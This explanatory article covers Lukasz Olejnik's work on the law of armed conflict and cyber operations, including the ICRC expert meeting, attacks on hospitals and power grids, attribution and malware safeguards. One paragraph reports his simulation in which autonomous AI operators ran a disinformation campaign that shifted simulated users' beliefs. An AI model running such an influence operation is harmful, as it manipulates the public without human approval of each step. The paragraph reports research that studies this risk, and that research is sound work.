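# Lukasz Olejnik on the law of armed conflict, cyber weapons and autonomous tools

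## Olejnik's work and the law it draws on

Lukasz Olejnik is a computer scientist and consultant who writes on cybersecurity, privacy and the use of computer networks in war. He advised the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva humanitarian organisation that works to protect victims of armed conflict, and co-edited its 2019 report on the human cost of cyber operations. A cyber operation is an action against or through a computer system to gain access and information or to cause an effect. His work draws on international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which limits how the parties to a conflict may fight. For much of the 2010s, governments argued over whether IHL covers cyber operations. They now broadly accept that it does, but disagree over what it forbids when an operation causes no physical damage.

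### From web privacy to cyber warfare

Olejnik did his doctorate on privacy at the French research institute INRIA. The ICRC's author page, *Lukasz Olejnik*, lists studies of how browsers leak a person's web history and how real-time advertising auctions spread personal data. Olejnik writes in *Biography* that this work contributed to changes in browsers and technical specifications. He served on the Technical Architecture Group of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, and holds a master's degree in information technology law from the University of Edinburgh. He was a cyberwarfare adviser at the ICRC. His contributor page at the law and security journal Just Security, *Lukasz Olejnik*, also lists a fellowship at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights. As of December 2026, he works independently and is a visiting senior research fellow in the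 Department of War Studies at King's College London.

Olejnik's training makes him a specialist in what malicious software can do and what its makers must have intended, but the ICRC's lawyers are the better authority on what a treaty requires. His summaries of the law are sometimes looser than theirs.

Olejnik has written two books for a wide readership. *Philosophy of Cybersecurity* covers topics from choosing a good password to how a cyberattack might start a war. In *My cybersecurity book*, he explains that *Philosophy of Cybersecurity* sets out realistic scenarios in which cyber operations destroy things, kill people or begin a conflict. It also includes an escalation ladder, which ranks the steps by which a confrontation grows more dangerous. He also rejects the idea that cyberspace is a "gray zone" without rules. The second book, *Propaganda*, is about disinformation and information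 warfare.

Propaganda has since become his main subject. His *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) examined whether language models could produce political content at scale while keeping up consistent personas. In August 2026 he and six co-authors followed it with a simulator of influence campaigns, described in *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The main experiments placed 1,000 AI operators in a simulated social network of 10,000 users. The researchers set the beliefs to shift, the direction of change and the limits on behaviour, and the software chose each action. Olejnik reports in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* that trust in Russia and support for eating insects rose compared with a baseline without the campaign, and that trust in public institutions fell in a campaign designed to lower it. The experiments show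 that AI can run a whole campaign without a person approving each step, but because the audience was also simulated, they do not measure how far such a campaign would move real people.

Little of this recent work concerns IHL. Most of his commentary on the law dates from around 2019, and his 2024 remarks on AI and autonomous weapons are short.

### When the law applies and what it requires

IHL applies once an armed conflict exists between states, or between a state and an organised armed group, and it covers only conduct linked to that conflict. A criminal gang that locks a hospital's files for ransom breaks domestic criminal law, but IHL does not apply if the gang wants only money and its extortion is unconnected to the fighting.

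This is why most cyberattacks fall outside IHL. Disruptive operations had so far taken place mostly in peacetime, the ICRC noted in its position paper of November 2019, *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations during Armed Conflicts*. Domestic criminal law, the United Nations Charter and the general law on state responsibility govern those cases. There were exceptions: the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia had all disclosed cyber operations against the Islamic State group, as ICRC lawyers recount in *Twenty years on* (2022). The exceptions have since multiplied. In a working paper of July 2026, *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict*, the ICRC describes wartime operations that cut power to hundreds of thousands of people and disrupted water supply, banking and transport. (ICT, for information and communication technologies, is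 the UN's usual term for what others call "cyber".)

The main rules on the conduct of hostilities are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 for wars between states. Customary law contains close equivalents, which also bind states that never ratified the Protocol, such as the United States. Four of the rules come up repeatedly in the debate on cyber operations:

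- Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52): parties may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 52(2), a military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time. Article 51(4) also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that the attacker cannot aim at a specific military objective or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires.
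- Proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57): an attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions (Articles 57 and 58): attackers must take constant care to spare civilians and take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce harm to them. Article 58 places a matching duty on the defending side, which the ICRC considers binding already in peacetime. Among the measures it suggests are separating military from civilian networks and taking the systems behind essential services off the internet.
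- Direct participation in hostilities (Article 51(3)): civilians who take a direct part in the fighting lose their protection from attack for as long as they do so.

Medical services and objects that the population needs to survive, such as drinking water installations, have stronger protection. Parties must respect and protect the former, and Article 54 forbids them to attack, destroy, remove or render useless the latter. Article 36 applies before any fighting and requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would break the law.

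### The dispute over whether IHL applies at all

In 2013 a UN group of governmental experts, a small panel of states that decides by consensus, agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do with ICTs. UNIDIR's *GGE Recommendations International Law* (2019) reproduces the text. Chinese and Russian delegates objected to naming IHL during the next round, according to *The UN GGE is dead*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR). The 2015 report therefore listed the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction without naming IHL as their source.

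The compromise failed in 2017, when the next group broke up without a report. A few states, including Cuba and reportedly Russia and China, rejected three additions to the text: a right to respond to unlawful acts (a veiled reference to countermeasures), a right of self-defence, and IHL. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) gives this account and condemns the refusal as irresponsible, arguing that no international lawyer could deny that all three apply. Cuba's delegation said that accepting IHL would "legitimize a scenario of war and military actions" in the field of ICTs.

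This objection conflates two bodies of law. The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force. IHL governs how parties fight once they are at war, whoever started it, and does not permit anyone to start a war. Cuba's worry arguably fits the other two disputed items, countermeasures and self-defence, better, since both entitle a state to act against another, and a government that expects to be accused of hacking has reason to resist them.

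In its 2019 position paper, the ICRC argues that affirming that IHL applies to cyber warfare does not legitimise it, any more than it legitimises any other kind of warfare, because the UN Charter still prohibits the use of force. The ICRC adds that IHL even sets some limits on the militarisation of cyberspace, since it bars states from developing capabilities that would violate it. The ICRC also argues that treaties drafted before the internet can cover malware. It relies on Article 36, because a duty to review new weapons under existing law would make no sense if that law did not apply to them. It also cites the International Court of Justice, which held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that IHL applies to all kinds of weapons, including "those of the future".

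The reply is legally convincing, but it cannot rule out the political effect Cuba feared. Detailed talk about lawful cyber warfare could still make cyber warfare seem normal. Diplomats addressed that fear in the wording of their texts. The ICRC proposed to a UN working group a paragraph stating that IHL "should not be construed, or interpreted, as legitimizing the resort to conflict", which is close to the wording of the Protocol's preamble. In 2021 a new group of governmental experts noted by consensus, in paragraph 71(f) of its report, that IHL applies only in armed conflict and that recalling its principles does not legitimise or encourage conflict.

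Olejnik welcomed the position paper when it came out, but wrote in *ICRC on some basic rules of cyberwarfare* that merely agreeing that IHL applies "is not enough"; states have to work out how it applies, and what that means technically as well as in policy. He gives the example of indiscriminate weapons. A destructive worm spreads by itself because somebody designed, built and released it to do so, and an attack that cripples infrastructure also takes a deliberate decision. The ICRC agrees that self-propagation has to be built in, and notes that many known attacks hit only their intended targets. An attacker who claims that a worm spread by accident therefore usually has a weak legal excuse.

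The ICRC also cautions that keeping an operation confined to its target can be technically difficult, and that a precisely aimed operation may still be unlawful, for instance if its target is a hospital. Olejnik's summary of the law is too broad where he writes that IHL explicitly puts hospitals, power grids and water sanitation off-limits. Hospitals and drinking water have special protection, but the treaties do not list power grids in the same way. A grid has the ordinary protection of a civilian object, which it loses if it becomes a military objective.

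Governments' positions have changed a great deal since 2017. In October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings together all states, adopted a resolution affirming that IHL protects civilians in armed conflict against the risks of ICT activities. In its July 2026 statement *Global Mechanism on ICTs*, the ICRC called the resolution the proper starting point for the UN's new permanent forum on the subject. On 7 December 2026 a conference in Jordan issued the *Declaration on Preserving Humanity in War* (2026) on behalf of 133 states. They pledged to keep military AI under human control and described the central challenge as implementing existing law rather than a lack of law, as Xinhua reported in *High-level conference in Jordan adopts declaration on upholding laws of war* (2026). The declaration is a political commitment and creates no new treaty duties.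 Still, the six states that launched the initiative behind it included China, whose delegates had resisted any mention of IHL in 2015.

### What counts as an attack

Most of the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply only to "attacks", which Article 49 of the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence".

There is wide agreement that a cyber operation is an attack if those who launch it can expect it to cause death, injury or physical damage. The ICRC includes foreseeable indirect effects, such as the deaths of intensive-care patients after an operation against the electricity network cuts off a hospital's supply. There is disagreement about operations that disable a system without damaging its hardware. Suppose that in wartime one side's malware shuts down the other side's commercial banks for a week, after which every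 machine runs as before. If loss of function is enough to make this an attack, it is a direct attack on civilian objects and plainly illegal, but if an attack requires physical damage, the ban on attacking civilian objects does not apply.

The ICRC takes the second view, that an operation designed to disable a computer or a network is an attack, whether it uses a bomb or code. It argues that rules meant to protect civilians would fail in their purpose if a belligerent could switch off a country's banking or communications without triggering them. The treaty text also gives this view some support, since Article 52(2) lists neutralisation alongside destruction and capture as a result of attacks. France adopted a broad reading in 2019, under which even a temporary and reversible loss of service can make an operation an attack.

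Israel's deputy attorney general, Roy Schöndorf, defended the narrow reading in 2020, saying that an attack must be expected to cause physical damage. The word "violence" supports that reading, as does the long-standing view that jamming a radio signal is not in itself an attack. The humanitarian argument for it is that a reversible shutdown does less harm than a missile, so the law should not discourage it. But the broad reading still lets armies disable military objectives by cyber means. It bars them only from disabling civilian ones, and it requires commanders to count lost services when they weigh civilian harm. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential restatement of the law by an international group of experts, falls in between. Its Rule 92 refers to injury, death, damage or destruction, and most of the experts counted a loss of function as damage if the repair requires new physical parts.

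Civilians keep some protection under the narrow reading. Medical services and objects indispensable to survival are specially protected whatever form the harm takes, and the duty of constant care in Article 57 covers military operations in general. Some operations, however, are not attacks under either reading. In a post on the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, carried by follow.it's *Security, Privacy & Tech Inquiries* feed, Olejnik described a hacked prayer app that pushed defection messages to millions of phones. Sending such messages does not damage or disable anything.

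Data raises a further problem, because the Protocol protects civilian "objects" and no IHL treaty mentions data. States and experts have recognised that the protection of some objects, such as hospitals, extends to the data they rely on, such as patient records. The position is unsettled for tax records, bank accounts and electoral rolls. Most of the Tallinn experts held that data is not an object, because an object in the ordinary sense is visible and tangible. The ICRC replies that moving files from paper to digital form should not reduce their protection, and that deleting essential records can hurt civilians more than destroying physical things. If data is not an object, civilian records destroyed in an attack on a military target may not count in the proportionality assessment, unless their loss leads to some other harm that does.

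Neither question is closer to a formal answer than it was in 2019. Zhou (2026), an ICRC legal adviser, still lists both as open in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*. Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico, Switzerland and the ICRC published a draft text on IHL and ICTs on 1 April 2026, after consulting governments, technology companies and others. In July, while the text was still unfinished, the ICRC asked governments to concentrate on operations that cause non-physical damage.

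## How cyber operations harm civilians, and why their authors are hard to identify

To find out how cyber operations can harm civilians, the ICRC brought 20 outside experts to Geneva on 14–16 November 2018. They included security researchers from Google, Microsoft, Kaspersky and the Chinese company Qihoo 360, specialists in hospitals and electricity grids, and legal advisers from the American and French military cyber commands. Olejnik and Laurent Gisel, a senior legal adviser at the ICRC, organised the meeting and edited the 2019 report on it, *The Potential Human Cost of Cyber Operations*.

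### What the meeting could establish

The experts spoke in a personal capacity. Gisel and Olejnik sent them a background document in advance. Each of the six sessions opened with short presentations, followed by a general discussion. The published record summarises the discussion without naming speakers. The ICRC says that neither the record nor the background document necessarily represents its views.

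This format suits questions about what is technically possible. People who had taken malware apart could explain how an attack on a power grid works, and the record includes their disagreements. The format is less reliable for judging how often such attacks happen or how likely they are. Many of the figures come from a single unnamed expert. The group also worked from the most sophisticated operations publicly known at the time, nearly all of them from peacetime, while governments kept their best tools secret. None of the 20 participants came from an institution in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East, although several of the cases they discussed took place in Iran and Saudi Arabia.

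### From access to effect

The experts described operations with the "cyber kill chain", a model in seven steps:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker learns which software the target runs and who works there.
2. Weaponisation: the attacker builds a tool, such as a PDF file with malicious code inside.
3. Delivery: the tool reaches the target, for example by email.
4. Exploitation: the code takes advantage of a flaw in the target's software, or a member of staff falls for a trick.
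5. Installation: the attacker adds software that keeps the way in open.
6. Command and control: the attacker sends instructions to that software.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker copies, alters or deletes data, or disrupts a physical process.

Attackers often repeat or skip steps in a cyber operation. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran, had built-in rules for when to release its payload, the code that does the harm. One expert estimated that the whole 2018 Olympic Destroyer operation, which wiped computers, took about two months.

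Step four usually needs an exploit, which consists of knowledge of a programming mistake and a sequence of actions that takes advantage of it. Prices had risen a hundredfold since 2000 because flaws in the best products had become scarce while demand stayed strong. In 2018 an exploit for some products cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and potentially a million, while a bug in an Internet of Things device, such as a connected camera, might cost $10,000. But attackers can do harm without spending much. The experts saw a shift towards free tools, which still work against badly defended targets and reveal less about who is using them.

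### Hospitals and medical devices

The experts agreed that health care was particularly vulnerable, since hospitals had connected more and more equipment without improving their security to match. Hospitals also attract criminals who use ransomware, software that locks data until the victim pays, because patients cannot wait for staff to restore it from backups.

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread by itself to more than 150 countries. In the United Kingdom it disrupted over a third of hospital trusts and about 8% of general practices. They cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, including those of at least 139 patients who needed urgent care.

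Medical devices typically stay in use for 5–15 years or longer, and many run software that the manufacturer no longer updates. Hospitals often cannot fix this themselves, because certification rules leave repairs to the manufacturer, and a hospital that installs its own update could be liable if the device then fails. In their background document, Gisel and Olejnik called it technically possible but complex for an intruder to make a pacemaker deliver a lethal shock or an insulin pump give an overdose, and they did not know whether anyone could carry out such attacks on a large scale. The experts disagreed about accidental infection. One thought that malware would have to be purpose-built to affect a medical device, while others pointed out that many devices run on the same general-purpose operating systems that ordinary worms infect.

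A hospital that loses its systems can usually send urgent cases elsewhere. Gisel and Olejnik were therefore more concerned about an attack on every hospital in a region, which would leave patients with nowhere to go. Such an attack might also overwhelm the device manufacturers, who would have to repair all the equipment at once.

### Power, water and factories

Industrial control systems are the computers that run physical processes, such as distributing electricity or treating water. An attack on one has three stages: getting into the operator's office network, moving from there into the control system, and producing a harmful effect in the physical process. The last stage is the hardest. An intruder in a chemical plant's network still has to understand the chemistry and the machinery, and defeat the safety systems that would otherwise shut the plant down.

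By 2019, two cyber operations were confirmed to have caused physical destruction, Stuxnet in 2010 and an attack on a German steel mill in 2014. Triton, discovered in 2017, was potentially more dangerous to people. It could reprogram the safety systems that are a plant's last defence against an accident, and the attackers who used it at a Saudi petrochemical plant probably wanted to cause an explosion. The experts said that in 2015 they would not have imagined so severe a threat appearing so soon.

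Ukraine had suffered the most damaging attacks on electricity supply. In 2015 attackers cut off 230,000 people for a few hours. Engineers restored the power by hand, but needed up to a year to get automated control back at some facilities. One expert used this case to estimate the labour involved:

| Operation | Estimated number of people |
|---|---|
| Getting into an office network or a control system | 1–2 |
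| Producing a physical effect | 4–10, with advanced expertise |
| Ukraine 2015, access | 4–5 |
| Ukraine 2015, effects | 20–25 |
| Triton 2017, whole operation | about 6 |

The attackers in Ukraine wanted to hit five distribution sites but had only enough people for three at a time. When they turned to the other two, the operators discovered them and disconnected the equipment. The same expert thought an industrial attack could generally take from a few people to a hundred, with most tasks needing tens. These estimates are based on a handful of cases and predate AI tools that can do part of the work. Every group that researchers were tracking had also worked for at least 18 months before it could produce a physical effect.

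The experts doubted that attackers could easily cause damage on a very large scale. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had modelled a hypothetical attack on 50 American generators that blacked out 93 million people. One expert objected that the attackers would have to pick the right 50, because a random selection was unlikely to remove enough capacity. Plants also differ so much that a tool built for one often fails at another. However, SWP (2024), a German foreign-policy institute, describes a later trend that makes access easier, in which operators connect industrial equipment designed for isolated networks to the internet.

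### Trusted suppliers and the internet's core

Computers generally accept updates from a trusted software supplier, so an attacker who gets into the supplier's systems can reach all its customers. In June 2017 attackers distributed the NotPetya malware this way through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used. NotPetya then spread by itself, encrypted disks and left computers unusable. It crippled the shipping company Maersk, which caused congestion at 76 ports. It also interrupted vaccine production, although existing stocks filled the gap. At Chernobyl, staff had to measure radiation by hand. The total damage was well over $1 billion, and some estimates reached $10 billion.

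One expert estimated that most of the world's computers were only one or two steps from a trusted system that a determined attacker could compromise. In *ICRC report on cyberoperations*, his commentary on the meeting, Olejnik cited this estimate and concluded that a state that broke into such systems in advance would find later attacks significantly easier. The method is also hard to confine to one target, since the attacker may have little control over who installs the tainted software.

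The experts were less worried about the core of the internet. The domain name system, which turns names such as icrc.org into numerical addresses, runs on hundreds of servers around the world, and they thought serious interference with the whole system was unlikely. They also thought large cloud companies were generally well protected, but the failure of a big cloud service could still cause serious harm, for instance where ambulance services depend on it.

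Smaller attacks can also spread further than the attacker expects. Flooding a single website with traffic may block the networks that lead to it, and if a cloud company hosts the site, the flood may cut off the company's other customers too. In 2016 such an attack on Dyn, a domain name service provider, affected the websites of the BBC and The New York Times.

### The evidence on deaths

Gisel and Olejnik wrote in the ICRC's *The potential human cost of cyber operations* that when the expert meeting opened, there had been no reports of a cyberattack causing a death. One expert wondered why, since such attacks seemed capable of killing. One possible answer from the discussion was that nobody had identified an attacker who targeted health care intending to kill. Another was that hospitals rarely investigated incidents thoroughly, which Olejnik put as a question, "is anyone even looking?" If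 a device failed and a patient died, it would therefore be difficult to establish that a cyberattack was to blame.

If attackers had the means to kill but no motive, a war could give them one. If investigators were overlooking deaths from cyberattacks, the absence of confirmed cases was poor evidence that existing attacks were harmless.

A later cyberattack in London contributed to a patient's death, though there is no sign that the attackers wanted to kill. On 3 June 2024 criminals used ransomware against Synnovis, a company that does blood tests and other laboratory work for National Health Service (NHS) hospitals. The attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025). The hospitals could no longer match blood for transfusions and had to give everyone type O, which contributed to a national shortage, Sky News reported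 in *Patient's death linked to cyber attack on NHS, hospital trust says*.

A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack (Digital Health, *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider*, 2025). The trust did not say how much the attack had contributed to the death.

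IHL did not cover this peacetime crime, but the case is relevant to war because an ordinary delay at a contractor caused the harm, without any tampering with medical devices. The link came to light only because the trust reviewed the patient's care in detail, as it does after any unexpected death. A hospital in a war zone may not have the staff or records to do the same.

### Spying that looks like sabotage

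Spying and sabotage may begin with the same steps to gain and keep access. Often the main difference is the payload, which the attacker can add at the end. The malware VPNFilter infected large numbers of internet routers. It could monitor traffic, collect data from industrial systems or, on command, make the router unusable. The owner of an infected router could not tell which of these the attacker intended.

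This creates a risk of overreaction. Suppose a government finds foreign malware in the control network of its power grid during a crisis. The intruders may only be mapping the grid, or they may be planning to shut it down the following week. Officials who prepare for the worst case may retaliate against what was only espionage. Spying can also break equipment by accident, which makes it look even more like an attack. Olejnik warned that when the stakes are high and time is short, escalation could get out of control.

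The government is sometimes right to be afraid, though. Intruders who gained access for spying can later use it for sabotage, and they may not have decided yet what to do with it. Better information about their present intentions would therefore reduce the danger but not remove it.

Some of the experts proposed that states put a hidden digital marker in malware meant only for espionage, so that victims who found the malware could recognise the marker. Others doubted that attackers would use a marker that helped to identify them. They also pointed out that criminals could copy the marker to disguise a destructive attack, and that spying tools are easy to adapt for destruction.

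### Who did it, and which state is responsible

Attribution means establishing who carried out an operation and which state, if any, is responsible. Kaspersky researchers write on Securelist, the company's research site, that the technical part of this work nearly always relies on analysing digital traces, unless a human source reveals the answer. Those traces can mislead investigators. Attackers buy tools, reuse leaked ones and hire other groups, so the code may point to its developer rather than its user. They can also plant false clues. The makers of Olympic Destroyer seem to have built it to look like the work of other groups, and the researchers thought the makers wanted investigators to find it.

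Identifying the attackers does not settle whether a state is legally responsible. *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (Kastelic, 2022) treats facts, law and politics as separate sides of attribution, and *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Coco and Rotondo, 2025) also distinguishes several types of it. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state answers for its own organs, such as a military cyber unit, and for private groups that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Proof that hackers worked from a particular country establishes neither link. A government with enough proof must then make a political decision about whether to accuse anyone publicly.

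In *Potential human costs of cyber operations*, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Gisel and Olejnik (2019) wrote that whoever uses malware is responsible for any violation, whether they developed it or adapted someone else's. No specific rule made the original developer responsible for later misuse, but Gisel and Olejnik suggested that states could create one, as they have for explosives left behind after a war.

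Gisel and Olejnik listed the difficulty of attributing cyber operations among the meeting's four main concerns. Those who break IHL cannot be held to account unless they are identified, and states that expect to be able to deny an attack may be more willing to launch one. Weak attribution makes the law harder to enforce but does not change what it requires. A state that disables a hospital's computers in wartime breaks the law even if no one can prove it, and one expert observed that such a state knows what it is doing. Armed forces already at war do not always need to know who launched a particular operation, because they may attack only lawful targets and can often determine on other grounds whether a target is lawful. Attribution matters more outside an armed conflict, because a victim cannot accuse another state of an illegal use of force without connecting that state to the operation.

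The experts also thought that attribution might become easier in wartime, because attackers in a hurry would accept a higher risk of detection. Olejnik agreed that a lack of time would leave "more rough edges". This was a plausible prediction, but the experts had few wartime operations to study. It is weakest for attacks that a state has prepared in advance, and the same experts expected belligerents to activate tools they had already planted in their targets, perhaps in peacetime, when they had time to hide their tracks. Even if haste helps investigators identify a group of hackers, it may not give them any evidence that a state directed the group.

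## Choosing targets and limiting harm

Even an attacker nobody can identify must choose a lawful target and limit harm to everyone else. Olejnik argued in 2019 that this is technically possible, because cyber tools can be aimed and someone has to deliberately design and release an indiscriminate one.

### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet's makers designed its payload to work only on a particular configuration of Siemens controllers, the industrial computers that ran the Iranian centrifuges. The worm nevertheless spread well beyond its target. Gisel and Olejnik record that it apparently went further than its makers expected, despite limits they had built in, and that it was still circulating in 2018. Its makers could therefore control which machines it damaged much better than which computers it reached. The infection was a nuisance to the civilians who owned those computers, but it did not wreck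 their equipment.

NotPetya fits Olejnik's description of an indiscriminate tool. Its makers deliberately gave it the ability to spread itself and a payload that disabled ordinary office computers. They may have cared only about Ukraine and not about Maersk. In an armed conflict that would be no excuse, because an attack with a weapon the attacker cannot contain is indiscriminate under Article 51(4) even if the attacker does not want to hit bystanders.

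For the same reason, Olejnik's word "deliberately" is too strict if read as a legal test. A programmer may deliberately make malware copy itself without intending the consequences. Experts at the ICRC's 2018 meeting said that operators normally lose control of such malware once they release it, and that any software may contain errors. Some added that nobody could give a cyber weapon an error rate like the one armed forces use for a bomb, since its real effects become clear only after release. Another expert replied that bombs also miss, because of bad weather or human error. The group left open whether all self-replicating malware is indiscriminate. Stuxnet suggests that some is not, but a careless programmer could produce an indiscriminate weapon without meaning to.

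### Technical safeguards

In January 2020 the ICRC held a second expert meeting, on how armed forces could reduce the risk to civilians. It published the findings in 2021 in the ICRC's *Avoiding civilian harm from military cyber operations during armed conflicts*. Mačák and Lawson (2021), in *Avoiding civilian harm during military cyber operations*, summarise the main recommendations, and Olejnik, in *On civilian harms from military cyber operations*, reviews the technical measures one by one. Five of them are features that developers can build into malware:

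- Configuration checks ("system-fencing"): the payload runs only on a computer that exactly matches the target, as with Stuxnet. This protects bystanders even if the malware reaches them. It depends on detailed knowledge of the target, and it fails if a civilian plant happens to use the same set-up.
- Geographic limits ("geo-fencing"): the malware works only within a chosen range of internet addresses. Olejnik points out that a network's addresses may not form one continuous block, which makes errors likely. An address is also no proof that the computer behind it is military.
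- Kill switches: the malware stops working after a set time, or when its operator sends a signal. This limits its spread and makes it harder for others to reuse. But the signal needs a working connection, which the defenders may cut while fighting the malware. The 2018 experts warned that even malware with a programmed stop can keep spreading. A kill switch also does nothing to repair damage already done.
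- Self-deletion: the malware removes itself once the payload has run. Olejnik calls this a double-edged sword, because the victims then find it harder to work out what happened and the attacker finds it easier to hide.
- Reversible encryption: the attacker locks the victim's data, as ransomware does, and releases the password when the operation ends. This avoids permanent loss but does not help anyone who needs the system in the meantime. Olejnik adds that some states, such as France, could consider it a use of force.

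The experts thought the most reliable safeguard was to keep a tool under direct human command throughout the operation, so that a person who sees something going wrong can stop it. The constant communication this requires makes the operation easier to detect and attribute, but the experts expected attackers to worry less about that in wartime. Olejnik accepts the advice, provided the operators understand the consequences of their actions. Mačák and Lawson recommend that armed forces consult a wide range of specialists and put the specialists' advice into plain language for decision-makers.

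More broadly, Olejnik criticised the experts for not assessing whether armed forces would use these measures in practice. Most of the measures have drawbacks for the attacker. A configuration check may stop the malware from working if the target replaces its equipment, and defenders who discover a kill switch may use it themselves. Self-deletion, however, also helps the attacker hide, so it is probably the measure that attackers are most willing to adopt. Olejnik was equally doubtful about a suggestion that states upload their malware, once used, to VirusTotal, a public service for examining suspicious files. That would help everyone defend against the malware, but the state that built it could hardly use it again.

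Defenders can also make protected systems easier to recognise. One proposal was to give hospitals and other protected facilities a digital marker, so that a worm could check for it and leave them alone. Olejnik objects that governments often keep their lists of critical infrastructure secret, and a marker would reveal what is on them. This objection is much weaker for hospitals, whose location and purpose are usually public, than for a little-known control centre in a power grid.

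### The port example

The experts illustrated careful targeting with a port that handles both military and civilian cargo. An attacker could close the port by putting ransomware on the whole system, or it could corrupt only the data for particular terminals, ships or containers, so that the enemy's military supplies are held up while civilian shipping continues. But Olejnik expects the port to shut down anyway as a precaution, as Ireland's public health service did with many of its systems in 2021.

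In a proportionality assessment, the military advantage here is the delay to particular military shipments. According to the ICRC's *The Principle of Proportionality* (2023), this advantage must be real and quantifiable, and it cannot include political or economic gains or a fall in civilian morale. If the port stays open, civilian harm is likely to be small, perhaps a few misdirected civilian containers. If it closes, the attacker has to consider what goods the port normally handles and how long it will be shut. A day's delay to furniture matters little, while a long interruption to medicines or grain could endanger lives.

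The treaty's proportionality rule lists only death, injury and damage to civilian objects, so traders' financial losses from a delay do not count by themselves. The ICRC also counts civilian systems that stop working. On the narrow reading of "attack", the closure would count only if it led to death, injury or physical damage. Corrupting the cargo data might not even be an attack on that reading, and then the proportionality rule would not apply.

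The attacker must include the shutdown only if it is foreseeable. The test is what a reasonable commander would foresee, meaning a trained and experienced person who uses the reasonably available information in good faith. The ICRC reports general agreement that in cyber operations this information should include expert technical advice. Since the Irish case, a competent adviser should know that organisations may switch off healthy systems when they suspect an intrusion.

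Olejnik complains that the report by the ICRC's experts lacks an understanding of such chains of events, but he also quotes a passage from it that describes one. An attacker enters a power grid to cut off a military facility. The computer emergency response team takes this for an attack on the whole grid and shuts it down, which leaves civilians without power. The experts advised attackers to take such responses into account, but they do not seem to have applied this advice to the port.

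It would be a weak defence for an attacker to argue that the port's managers made the decision to close it. The military advantage must be direct, with nothing intervening between the attack and the gain, but for civilian harm the ICRC counts all the indirect consequences that an attacker can foresee, including a victim's predictable reaction.

A shutdown is still not certain. The Irish health service was dealing with ransomware, which is hard to miss, but a port might mistake a few wrong container records for clerical errors. Whether it shuts down depends largely on whether it notices the intruder. This complicates the experts' advice on human command, because following that advice makes detection more likely. Being discovered in wartime may do the attacker little harm, but it could close the port to civilians.

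The attacker should therefore weigh the shutdown by its likelihood, its duration and what it would interrupt. The attack may still be lawful, for instance if the military cargo is important and the port would probably reopen within hours. But an attacker who counts the stoppage of all military cargo as an advantage must also count the stoppage of civilian cargo as harm. The harm may also extend to other countries that use the port. *Scenario 28*, a worked legal example from the CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Tallinn, examines whether and how proportionality applies when an operation against a military command system may also disrupt universities in a neutral state.

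None of this makes bombing the port a better choice. Several experts at the 2018 meeting thought that cyber operations could spare civilians, because a disabled facility may return to service sooner than a bombed one. One expert wondered when the law might begin to require the cyber option. One obstacle was that commanders had well-developed methods for estimating the civilian harm from a bomb but no similar methods for malware.

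### Civilians with smartphones

Soldiers may attack a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities, but no treaty defines what that means. The ICRC proposed a three-part test in 2009. Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025), in *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations*, apply it to digital activities. An act must meet all three conditions:

- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to people or objects protected from attack.
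- Direct causation: the harm results directly from the act, or from a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part.
- Belligerent nexus: the act is designed to cause that harm, helping one side in the war at the other's expense.

The Tallinn Manual generally accepts these conditions, though states and scholars still dispute parts of the ICRC's guidance. When in doubt, soldiers must presume that a civilian is not taking part in hostilities.

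In a 2022 WIRED article, Olejnik considered how using Ukraine's Diia app could affect civilians' legal protection. Ukrainians use Diia for digital identity documents and government services, and after the Russian invasion the government added e-Enemy, a feature for reporting Russian troop movements. Diia had 19 million users by May 2023, according to Axios' *Ukrainians use the same app to file taxes and track Russian troops* (2023), although that figure does not show how many used e-Enemy. In a passage reproduced in 9to5Mac's *Diia app*, Olejnik argued that people who use a phone to help the army could be considered, along with their phones, sensors in a military intelligence system. He added, in lines also quoted in Schneier's *Smartphones and Civilians in Wartime* (2022), that civilians do not lose protection just by having the app installed, because what matters is actual use.

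Greipl and colleagues agree that installation is not enough, but they think use is not always enough either. The comparison with a sensor explains why the reports are valuable to an army, but not whether a particular report directly causes harm. An army can learn a great deal from a thousand photographs without basing an attack on any one of them. Olejnik also writes that people lose civilian status, which is imprecise. They remain civilians and lose only their protection from attack, for as long as they take part in hostilities.

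The clearest case for loss of protection is a report that leads directly to an attack. Peperkamp (2024), in *Technology and the Civilianization of Warfare*, recounts a Financial Times story about a Ukrainian who saw a Russian convoy and sent its location to a chatbot run by the security services. Ukrainian forces attacked the convoy half an hour later. Peperkamp finds it plausible that such a report counts as direct participation. According to Greipl and colleagues, it may count if the civilian supplies exact coordinates as part of a planned strike, or if an attack soon follows that is based mainly on the report.

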